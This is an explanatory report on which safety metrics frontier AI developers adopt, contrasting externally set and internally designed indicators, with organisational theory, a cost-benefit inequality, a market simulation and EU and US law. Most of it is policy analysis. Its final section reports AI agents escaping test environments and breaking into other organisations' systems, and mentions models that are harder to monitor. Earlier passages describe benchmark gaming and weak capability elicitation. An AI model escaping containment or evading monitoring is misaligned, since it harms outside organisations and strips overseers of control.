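# Which Safety Metrics AI Developers Adopt: Indicators Set from Outside and Indicators Designed Inside

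## Safety indicators, who sets them, and what it means to adopt one

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test how safe those models are before releasing them. They check, for example, whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Legislators, regulators, academics and non-profit groups also have views on what the companies should test and which results should worry them. A safety indicator is any quantity or graded judgement that someone uses to say how safe or dangerous an AI system or a developer's practice is. Examples include the percentage of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses and a rating of "High" for biological capability.

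Whether developers use the safety indicators that outsiders offer them or mostly their own depends on what counts as "use" and who counts as an outsider, and both are harder to define than they seem.

### Benchmarks, system cards, frameworks and outside tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which a model earns credit only when its answer exactly matches the correct one.

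A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI called its report for gpt-oss, a pair of models that other firms build into their own systems, a model card. Cards often include little detail about how the developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them ("frontier" models are the most capable at a given time). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that also tests models.

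In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the developer tests a model or the developer's practice. The developer still controls access. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but according to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

The organization that runs a test may not have designed it. Developers routinely run tests that outsiders wrote, and an outside evaluator can run a developer's own test.

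### The parts of an indicator

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes evaluation as a series of steps. The evaluator selects a target such as "bias", turns it into something observable, measures it, and judges the result against a standard of "good" or "safe enough". For safety decisions, it helps to add what happens after the judgement. An indicator then has five parts: the property someone wants to measure, the test, the score, the threshold and the consequence. The threshold is a value or described capability that, once reached, is supposed to trigger a safeguard, a delay or a halt.

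Several parties often contribute parts of a single indicator. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research, to approved customers only. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether the model can design DNA that binds strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that help switch genes on and off.

| Part | In the DNA design test | Where it came from |
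|---|---|---|
| Property | Skill at designing DNA sequences that bind to a chosen protein | OpenAI |
| Test | 50 prompts for each of 11 transcription factors | OpenAI made the prompts and took the proteins from Nucleobench, an existing benchmark |
| Score | How often the model's design beats one from Ledidi, a free design program | Outsiders built Ledidi and the prediction models that judge each design; OpenAI chose the comparison |
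| Threshold | An 80% win rate | OpenAI |
| Consequence | Evidence for or against a "High" biological rating, which requires safeguards before release | OpenAI |

The model fell well short of 80%. OpenAI decided what result would matter and what would follow from it, though someone could call this an outside indicator based on the test materials alone.

A government can also supply part of an indicator, by fixing the form of a threshold and when it must be set, while the developer chooses its value. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of risk, with at least one above the level the model has reached. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, signatories specify their own acceptance criteria. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points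 out that a company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, so that it cannot shift its tolerance when a release is near.

Many thresholds are descriptions with no numerical value. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, reserves the High biological rating for a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice making a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No single test measures that. The GPT-Rosalind card cites six tests in support of its High rating, and OpenAI explains a numerical threshold for two of them. One of these asks the model to pick out the working protein from five similar candidates. OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the point of concern because errors compound over the steps of a project. Five steps in a row succeed about 3% of the time at 50% each, and about 59% of the time at 90% each. This compounding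 is a reason to set a fairly high threshold, but it doesn't explain the choice of 50% in particular.

### Four kinds of origin

An indicator is externally set when a regulator, a government or a law fixes its definition, method or pass mark. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers count the operations themselves but cannot change the threshold.

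A third-party indicator comes from academics, non-profits, industry bodies or government institutes, and developers are free to ignore it. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on unpublished questions that SecureBio wrote about what went wrong in a virology experiment.

An adapted indicator is an outside indicator that a developer has altered to fit its own systems or decisions. The same card includes one based on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse about errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model must answer in its own words. OpenAI considers this version harder and more realistic, but nobody can compare its score with scores on the original.

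A developer defines and computes its internally designed indicators, and can revise them. For TroubleshootingBench, for example, OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write down 52 protocols they had used in the lab and to write three questions about realistic mistakes in each, for a total of 156 questions. The answers are not online, so a model cannot have memorised them.

Some indicators are hard to classify as internal or external. OpenAI built another of its question sets with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has not published it. The useful test is who can change or withdraw the indicator. OpenAI can do so with the Gryphon set, which makes it internally designed regardless of who wrote the questions.

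Developers can also use a borrowed test for something far from its original purpose without changing the test. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Winogender and WinoBias, which researchers built to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly run them as general measures of "bias", although they specifically measure the association of gender with occupation.

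### Validity

Validity is how well an indicator measures what it is meant to measure. Nobody can observe "harmlessness" directly, so every test of it measures a proxy, which may be good or poor. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

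Benchmarks designed by outsiders, even popular ones, can also fail to measure what their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should tend to rank models similarly, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. One reason may be that a word like "bias" covers several distinct things, in which case weak agreement would not make any single benchmark wrong. But the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, agreed more closely with benchmarks of reasoning than with other benchmarks of bias. Desai and colleagues add that this score is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. A developer can therefore report a respected academic indicator with every release and still tell readers little about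 bias.

Tests that developers choose themselves have the same problem. When OpenAI released an earlier model, o1-preview, it cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence that the model could not meaningfully help novices with hands-on laboratory work. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the direct test, in a real laboratory, was still unfinished. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a broader criticism of the field from an Anthropic paper of November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

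A model's capabilities also don't fully determine how much harm it will cause. Thresholds in frontier AI mostly concern capability, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as a proxy for risk, which proper risk criteria would express as the likelihood and severity of harm. A model with extensive knowledge of virology poses a different risk when it is available only to 40 vetted laboratories than when it is available in a free app. A developer may therefore have a good reason not to use an indicator, and adopting one does not by itself prove safety.

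### Four levels of adoption

Consider a hypothetical test called BioHelp, which consists of questions on how far a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. In this example, the threshold is 60% and a new model has just scored 62%.

At the lowest level of adoption, the developer computes the indicator. It runs BioHelp on the model and gets 62%. Perhaps a dozen employees know the figure, and nothing obliges them to act on it. The way the developer runs the test still matters. A model that refuses half the questions will score low even if it could answer them, which is why, in seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, developers state that they intend to draw out a model's full capability during testing.

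The second level is disclosure. The developer reports the 62% in the system card, with enough detail about the questions, scoring and model version for a reader to interpret it. A statement that biological testing raised no new concerns would not qualify.

At the third level, the developer ties the indicator to a threshold and commits in writing, before the result comes in, to what it will do if the model reaches that threshold. For instance, it might commit to adding filters on biological questions and stronger protection against theft if the model scores 60% or more. A developer that sees a score of 62% and then sets the threshold at 65% has only reached the second level.

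The indicator reaches the fourth level when it changes a decision. The developer delays the release, adds the filters, or limits access to vetted laboratories, and would not have done so if the score had been 55%. That last condition is hard to check from outside. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High and restricted it to approved customers, but the general-purpose model it was based on already had the same rating, and readers cannot tell from the card which of the six test results, if any, made a difference.

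A developer need not go through the levels in order. It can act on a score that it never publishes. It can also publish a score for years without using it in everyday decisions, which organisational researchers call decoupling. Or it can train the model until BioHelp reads 58% without reducing the danger. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

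The two-point difference between 62% and 60% may also reflect sampling error. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.62 × 0.38 / *n*), where *n* is the number of questions asked. With 108 questions, the size of OpenAI's adapted ProtocolQA, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 71%. Distinguishing 62% from 60% at that level of confidence would take roughly 2,300 questions. A serious threshold rule therefore has to specify what the developer does when the score is close to the threshold. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark articles they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

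### Why a simple count would mislead

Governments have fixed very few numerical safety metrics for general-purpose models. Developers therefore have few to adopt, which makes it hard to compare outside and inside indicators by counting them in system cards. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), no one has published a single authoritative set of thresholds for when frontier AI risks become severe, although governments and companies made that a goal at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British AI policy.

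EU law does set one number, 10²⁵ operations, to determine which models carry extra duties. Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it is practical to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds it easier to calibrate across developers than dataset size or money spent, but advises against using it alone. The report describes thresholds based on the results of risk evaluations as promising, but with practical problems still to solve.

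Legislators have mostly turned to process rules, which require a firm to assess and manage risk but let it choose the metrics. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. In Europe, the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Lena, 2026) objects that the Office must enforce against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies.

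Suppose a system card reports ten in-house tests, five from academics and none set by a government. The developer may have reported no government tests because none existed, rather than because it refused them. Comparing the other two counts favors in-house tests. A developer creates those because it wants them, so they reach the first level of adoption almost by definition, whereas academics publish benchmarks whether or not any company has asked for them. A fairer comparison starts from all the indicators available to a developer, including the ones it passed over, and records how far each was adopted. For mixed cases like the DNA design test, it also has to record who set the threshold, since counting only who supplied the test materials would credit outsiders with a decision that OpenAI made.

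## Theory: why organisations use some measures and ignore others

Researchers have studied for decades how schools, hospitals, employers and city governments respond to measures that outsiders want them to use. Their theories give different reasons why an organisation adopts a measure, and each leads to predictions that evidence from AI companies could support or contradict.

### Measures kept for outside audiences

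Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations' official procedures often differ from how their staff work. They argued that firms create formal procedures to look legitimate, as well as to coordinate work efficiently, which was the usual explanation. When laws, professions and public opinion treat a procedure as something a responsible organisation has, an organisation without it risks looking negligent, whether or not the procedure works. Their examples include safety and pollution. As these became public issues, organisations took on the programmes and professions that grew up around them.

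A procedure adopted for this reason may fit the work badly because it is too general, and procedures from different sources can conflict. The organisation could refuse the procedure, follow it rigidly, admit that it doesn't match the work, or promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan think it would lose support by doing any of these. It can instead decouple the procedure from the work, keeping the procedure for outsiders while staff work by other means. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for instance, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

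Decoupling need not be cynical, because staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to get good results. An AI developer that ignores its published indicator may be careless about safety, or its staff may rely on expert judgement that is better than the indicator.

The theory also suggests that decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily check quality. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but they cannot so easily check what a school has taught a graduate. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether an AI model writes working code, but has no way to tell whether it would help a rare malicious user make a weapon. We should therefore expect more decoupling in indicators of catastrophic risk than in indicators of everyday reliability. Meyer and Rowan also expect organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures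 but different practices. In AI, that would mean safety frameworks with similar headings and vocabulary but different tests and release decisions.

Organisations that depend on appearances try to minimise inspection, and outsiders often prefer not to look too closely either. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) draws on Power to warn that audits can become rituals that produce documents without providing assurance. If that happens in AI, auditors will confirm that a developer ran the tests listed in its policy but will seldom ask whether those were the right tests.

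### Firms that define their own compliance

Decoupling is easiest to picture when outsiders have specified the procedure, but laws are often too vague to specify one. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination. According to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that organisations therefore had to work out what the term meant and measure their own compliance.

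Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that judges came to defer to this "symbolic compliance". A judge might accept a complaints procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it helped anyone. In this way, the employers' idea of compliance became part of the law that governed them.

Process rules for AI leave developers similar freedom over their metrics. If Edelman's account carries over, regulators will gradually come to treat the developers' own thresholds as the standard of adequate care. The account would look weaker if regulators rejected those thresholds or imposed their own. One reason to doubt the parallel is that American courts dealt with a very large number of employers, while a regulator of frontier AI can examine a dozen companies one by one.

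### Rankings and targets

A ranking can change behaviour without legal enforcement. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) examines how American law schools responded when the magazine U.S. News & World Report began to rank them. Many administrators thought the ranking was a poor measure of legal education, but schools still moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores because those scores counted in the ranking. Contrary to what decoupling would suggest, the schools could not keep the measure separate from their real work. This implies that a score comparing AI developers with each other may affect them more than a better test that only one company reports.

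A measure tends to become less accurate when people use it to make decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart made the remark behind Goodhart's law in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, and added that using them this way also corrupts the activity being measured. For example, a school that drills its pupils for a test may raise their scores while teaching them less.

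With AI, the distortion can go in either direction. Developers want high scores on a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, so they are tempted to train on its questions. They want low scores on a test of dangerous capability, and they can get them by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. New questions can expose training on the benchmark. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Haimes and colleagues that compared models' scores on public questions with their scores on new questions of the same kind. For some models, the public scores were up to 16 percentage points too high. To expose a lack of effort on a capability test, another team has to try to get a higher score from the same model.

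A developer can also raise its ranking just by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

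### From having a measure to using it

Researchers in public administration have asked what makes managers use performance figures that their agencies already have. Patria de Lancer Julnes and Marc Holzer (2001) surveyed people in American state and local government for *Promoting the Utilization of Performance Measures in Public Organizations*. They distinguished adopting measures from using them in decisions. Resources, technical knowledge and outside requirements mattered more for adoption, while internal politics and culture mattered more for use.

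In *The Big Question for Performance Management*, Donald Moynihan and Sanjay Pandey (2010) surveyed senior managers in American local government. Managers reported using performance information more when it was readily available, the organisation's culture supported its use and they had the flexibility to change how things were done. Alexander Kroll's 2015 review, *Drivers of Performance Information Use*, lists a mature measurement system, support from leaders, clear goals and stakeholder involvement among the important drivers.

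Much of this research relies on managers' own reports, and managers have a reason to say that they use evidence. Public agencies also don't race rivals to release a product. If the findings apply to AI developers anyway, legal requirements and staff numbers should explain which indicators developers compute and disclose better than they explain which ones change a release. Whether an indicator changes a release would depend more on whether senior staff support it and whether the people who must act on it helped to design it. Internally designed indicators would therefore have an advantage regardless of their quality.

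### The case for and against self-evaluation

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends letting developers write their own risk policies and revise them often. He compares AI with nuclear power, where the American regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core. An equivalent assessment of AI and biological weapons would need to establish which production steps AI can help with, for which weapons and which people, and which safeguards would stop those people. When Karnofsky wrote, there were no incidents to count and no models that clearly posed the danger. He thought mature risk management could easily take decades to develop.

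Karnofsky recommends treating a company's commitments like an early version of a software product, released while still rough and revised as problems appear. Google DeepMind described its 2024 framework as exploratory in this sense. Karnofsky suggests that critics pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve the open questions. His argument is stronger because a developer's staff know how they trained a model, can change a test that isn't working within days, and can design it around the decision they have to make.

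Part of this argument has weakened since 2024. OpenAI has released models that it rates High for biological capability, so outsiders no longer have to write standards for purely hypothetical systems. But developers still hold most of the detailed evidence.

Williams and Scurrell, who belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, argue that no internal testing programme can be enough, for three reasons. First, a company that wants to release a model has a conflict of interest, so it tends to design tests to confirm that the model is ready and leaves little time to search for failures. Second, internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who can recognise a manipulative conversation that a child would find friendly. Third, tests before release cannot detect harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence.

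The third reason doesn't show that outsiders should do the testing. An outside team that tested only before release would miss the same harms, and the developer is better placed to monitor use afterwards because it holds the records. Developers could also address the familiarity problem themselves by hiring child psychologists and specialists in ageing, though the paper argues that companies under pressure to release have little motivation to do so. Conflict of interest is harder to fix from inside, which is why aviation, medicines and financial auditing all rely on outside checks.

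Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest, especially when the companies they test pay them. Williams and Scurrell accept this and propose rotating evaluators, protecting whistleblowers and requiring accreditation. They leave to future research the best test of their claim, which is to count the failures that outside evaluation catches and internal evaluation misses.

A supporter of Karnofsky's view could reply that a committee of outsiders may keep a poor metric in place for years. A critic could answer that a developer who is free to revise a test quickly can also relax it just before an inconvenient result. Both worries are reasonable, and they concern different jobs, which could be divided. The developer could design and revise the test, while an outsider runs it, approves changes to the threshold and publishes the result. This would keep much of the developer's local knowledge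 and reduce the conflict of interest, but it would slow revisions.

### A simple inequality for adoption

These theories suggest several costs and benefits that a developer might weigh. The inequality below is a device for sorting the evidence and does not come from any of the researchers above. In it, a firm adopts an indicator and publishes the result when

*D* + *M* + *pF* > *C* + *qL*

The example concerns a hypothetical test that the law requires, with invented amounts.

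| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | Value of the result for the firm's own decisions | $350,000 |
| *M* | Value in the market, such as customers' trust | $150,000 |
| *p* | Chance that a regulator detects a failure to adopt | 2% |
| *F* | Penalty if the regulator detects it | $5 million |
| *C* | Cost of running the test | $300,000 |
| *q* | Chance of a bad result | 10% |
| *L* | Loss if the firm publishes a bad result | $4 million |

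The expected penalty avoided is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, which brings the left side to $600,000. The expected loss from a bad result is $400,000, which brings the right side to $700,000, so the firm does not adopt the indicator. If the regulator raises the chance of detection to 10%, the expected penalty rises to $500,000 and the left side to $1 million, so the firm adopts it. The two sides are equal if the regulator raises the detection rate to 4%, or keeps it at 2% and doubles the penalty to $10 million.

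The firm can also run the test and keep the result private. The test is worth $350,000 to the firm's own decisions and costs $300,000, so the firm gains $50,000 even without enforcement. If the law requires publication, the firm gains from publishing only if *M* + *pF* exceeds *qL*. That requires a detection rate above 5%, slightly higher than before, because the firm gets the private benefit whether or not it publishes. If enforcement is weak, outsiders could therefore think that nobody runs a test that the company uses regularly.

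A firm that suspects its model is dangerous has less reason to publish. If *q* doubles to 20%, the right side rises to $1.1 million, and a 10% detection rate is no longer enough because the rate has to exceed 12%. Knowing about the danger may also be worth more to the firm, which would raise *D*, but the firm could get that benefit from a private test.

The inequality has no separate term for validity. An accurate test may be more useful for decisions, but a firm can still profit from an inaccurate one that customers trust. The firm can also change the terms by narrowing what the test covers, which lowers both the cost and the chance of a bad result. Outsiders can't observe most of these amounts, so the inequality is useful mainly for predicting the direction of a change. It also assumes that firms weigh these amounts, whereas Meyer and Rowan describe organisations that adopt a procedure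 because everyone takes it for granted.

### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation in which such pressures interact over 40 monthly rounds. Six fictional AI companies compete for 51 groups of customers. An evaluator publishes benchmark scores, a news outlet reports on events, four types of funder provide money, and a regulator responds to incidents. Fixed rules determine everyone's choices in one version, while in another, language models decide for the companies, funders and regulator.

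Each company has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and a company's score is the weighted sum of its abilities plus some random error. Companies don't know the weights and infer them from their scores. They divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and most of the research targets the abilities they believe the benchmarks reward. Customers need a different mix of abilities, and by the end of a run, safety makes up about 22% of what they need but only 15% of the weight in the average benchmark.

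The regulator can take seven kinds of action.

| Regulator's action | Main effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Obtain a voluntary commitment | Strengthens the company's public message on safety for a time |
| Publish an advisory | Business customers and cautious individuals trust leaderboards 10% less |
| Require safety disclosure | Strengthens the safety message; research becomes 5% less efficient |
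| Commission an audit | Research becomes 15% less efficient for three months |
| Impose a sanction | Research becomes less efficient and funders give 10% less |
| Open an emergency investigation | Allows immediate action after a critical incident |
| Issue liability guidance | Makes firms that deploy an open-source model liable after repeated incidents |

None of these actions sets a test or pass mark that a company must use, and an audit cannot block a release. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether companies would adopt an externally set indicator.

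Dave and colleagues used it to study whether evaluators should keep their test questions secret. They compared each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. In the runs with language models, moving from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between the two on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). The clinical benchmark mostly measured knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for reasoning, where the companies were stronger, so scores rose even though customers were no better off.

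This result provides little evidence about how companies respond to secrecy, because it depends heavily on the weights that the researchers gave the private tests. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights. The effect of changes in the companies' investment was indistinguishable from zero on 11 of the 13 benchmarks.

Another experiment let companies pay the evaluator for extra submissions and early access to new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the average gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly. The company modelled on a safety-focused developer gained market share while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. Two runs are too few to establish either effect.

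Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and make no predictions about real markets. They chose the benchmark weights themselves and estimated customers' needs from evidence about different professions. Nobody can check the results against real models' true abilities, because those abilities cannot be observed. The simulation also leaves out companies' internal tests, including those they use to decide whether to release a model. Evidence about which indicators developers adopt has to come from the companies' documents, staff and decisions.

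### Factors to look for in the evidence

The theories and the inequality suggest seven factors that could decide whether a developer uses an indicator. More than one can apply to the same case.

| Factor | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to decisions | Developers act on indicators designed around a choice they face | Indicators with no link to a release often change one |
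| Cost | Cheap, automated tests spread faster than slow studies with people | Developers adopt expensive tests just as readily |
| Validity | Developers drop an indicator after researchers show that it is flawed | Discredited indicators stay in use |
| Ownership | Developers act more often on indicators that they can revise | Outside indicators of similar quality change as many decisions |
| Enforcement | Adoption rises when detection becomes more likely | Adoption stays the same after inspections begin |
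| Market reward | Developers publish scores that customers or investors compare | They publish just as many scores that nobody compares |
| Freedom to define scope | Firms that decide which systems a rule covers often exclude their own | Firms with that freedom still report unfavourable cases |

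## Legal texts: what regulators require developers to measure

An AI safety law can set indicators from outside by specifying a number, such as a maximum failure rate, or by prescribing a test method without setting a pass mark. It can also require developers to assess a risk by a method they choose, or to disclose what they found. Developers then supply the indicator, and the law governs what they must do with it.

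The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most capable models. Almost everything these laws require is assessment or disclosure, whereas China's requirements for chatbots include pass rates and a minimum size for test sets.

### Process rules

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) examines when a regulator should let firms plan their own controls, and compares this with two more familiar approaches. To reduce factory smoke, for example, a regulator could require a particular filter or limit the pollution that leaves the chimney. Under a process rule, it would instead make each firm study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and check that the plan works.

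Regulators can sensibly require a specific technology, such as a filter, when firms are so alike that one solution suits them all, or limit a result, such as pollution, when an inspector can measure it cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see process rules, which have firms write their own plans for controlling risks, as most useful where firms differ and results are hard to measure. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, since developers offer different models to different users and no inspector can measure how much a model has raised the risk of a pandemic. But a firm that writes its own plan also pays for the controls in it and so has a reason to include too few. The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to recognise a weak plan.

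In food safety, for example, a meat plant identifies the points where contamination could enter, sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture combined such plans with its own limit on how often Salmonella could appear in samples. AI regulators in Europe and the United States have no equivalent limit, so they have to judge a developer's plan without an independent measure of whether it works.

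### Compute thresholds and other numbers

The most prominent number in these laws is the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). New York and Illinois use much the same definitions.

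A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold, and another two trillion tokens would put it above. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. Developers also keep training a model after the first run, and New York's law, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts that later computing too.

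Critics say the EU threshold may cover too many models and the California threshold too few. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold, considering capabilities as well, and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although tests by a US government centre indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the state should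 update its definitions.

Most of the other numbers in these laws are deadlines. One exception is New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers certain incidents, including cyberattacks carried out without human supervision, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It gives no figure for deciding whether a yearly chance of 60 deaths is material at 1 in 100, 1 in a million, or somewhere in between.

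### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but the Act does not name a fixed test method. Providers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and have testers try to make it misbehave.

Article 15 of the Act will similarly require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to state an accuracy level and the metric used in the instructions for use, but it lets them choose the metric. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

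For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a company identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment. The company may proceed only once it has found the risks acceptable.

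The chapter leaves the company considerable choice over tests. Evaluations must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing. Measure 3.2 gives examples of methods, such as benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies (which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help). Measure 3.4 allows risk estimates in numbers or words. One company could therefore report a 1–2% chance of €1–5 billion in damage while another reported the same risk as "moderate", and the two estimates would not be comparable.

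Under Measure 4.1, the company also sets its own risk tiers, but it has to justify why they keep risk acceptable and add a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do. The Code requires tiers for a few named risks, including cyber offence, and lets companies use other criteria for the rest if tiers are unsuitable.

After a release, the Code requires the company to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code gives evaluators the right to produce evidence but no influence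 over the score at which the company must act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that decline do not get the legal certainty that signatories receive, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign and claimed that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, but it still has to comply with the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

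### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million.

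The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

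A second round of questions followed incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the Office had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. She complained that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

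The Commission came closer to setting an indicator itself when it asked for a count of incidents than when it asked about the companies' procedures. But the companies still do the counting, and Virkkunen said they sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

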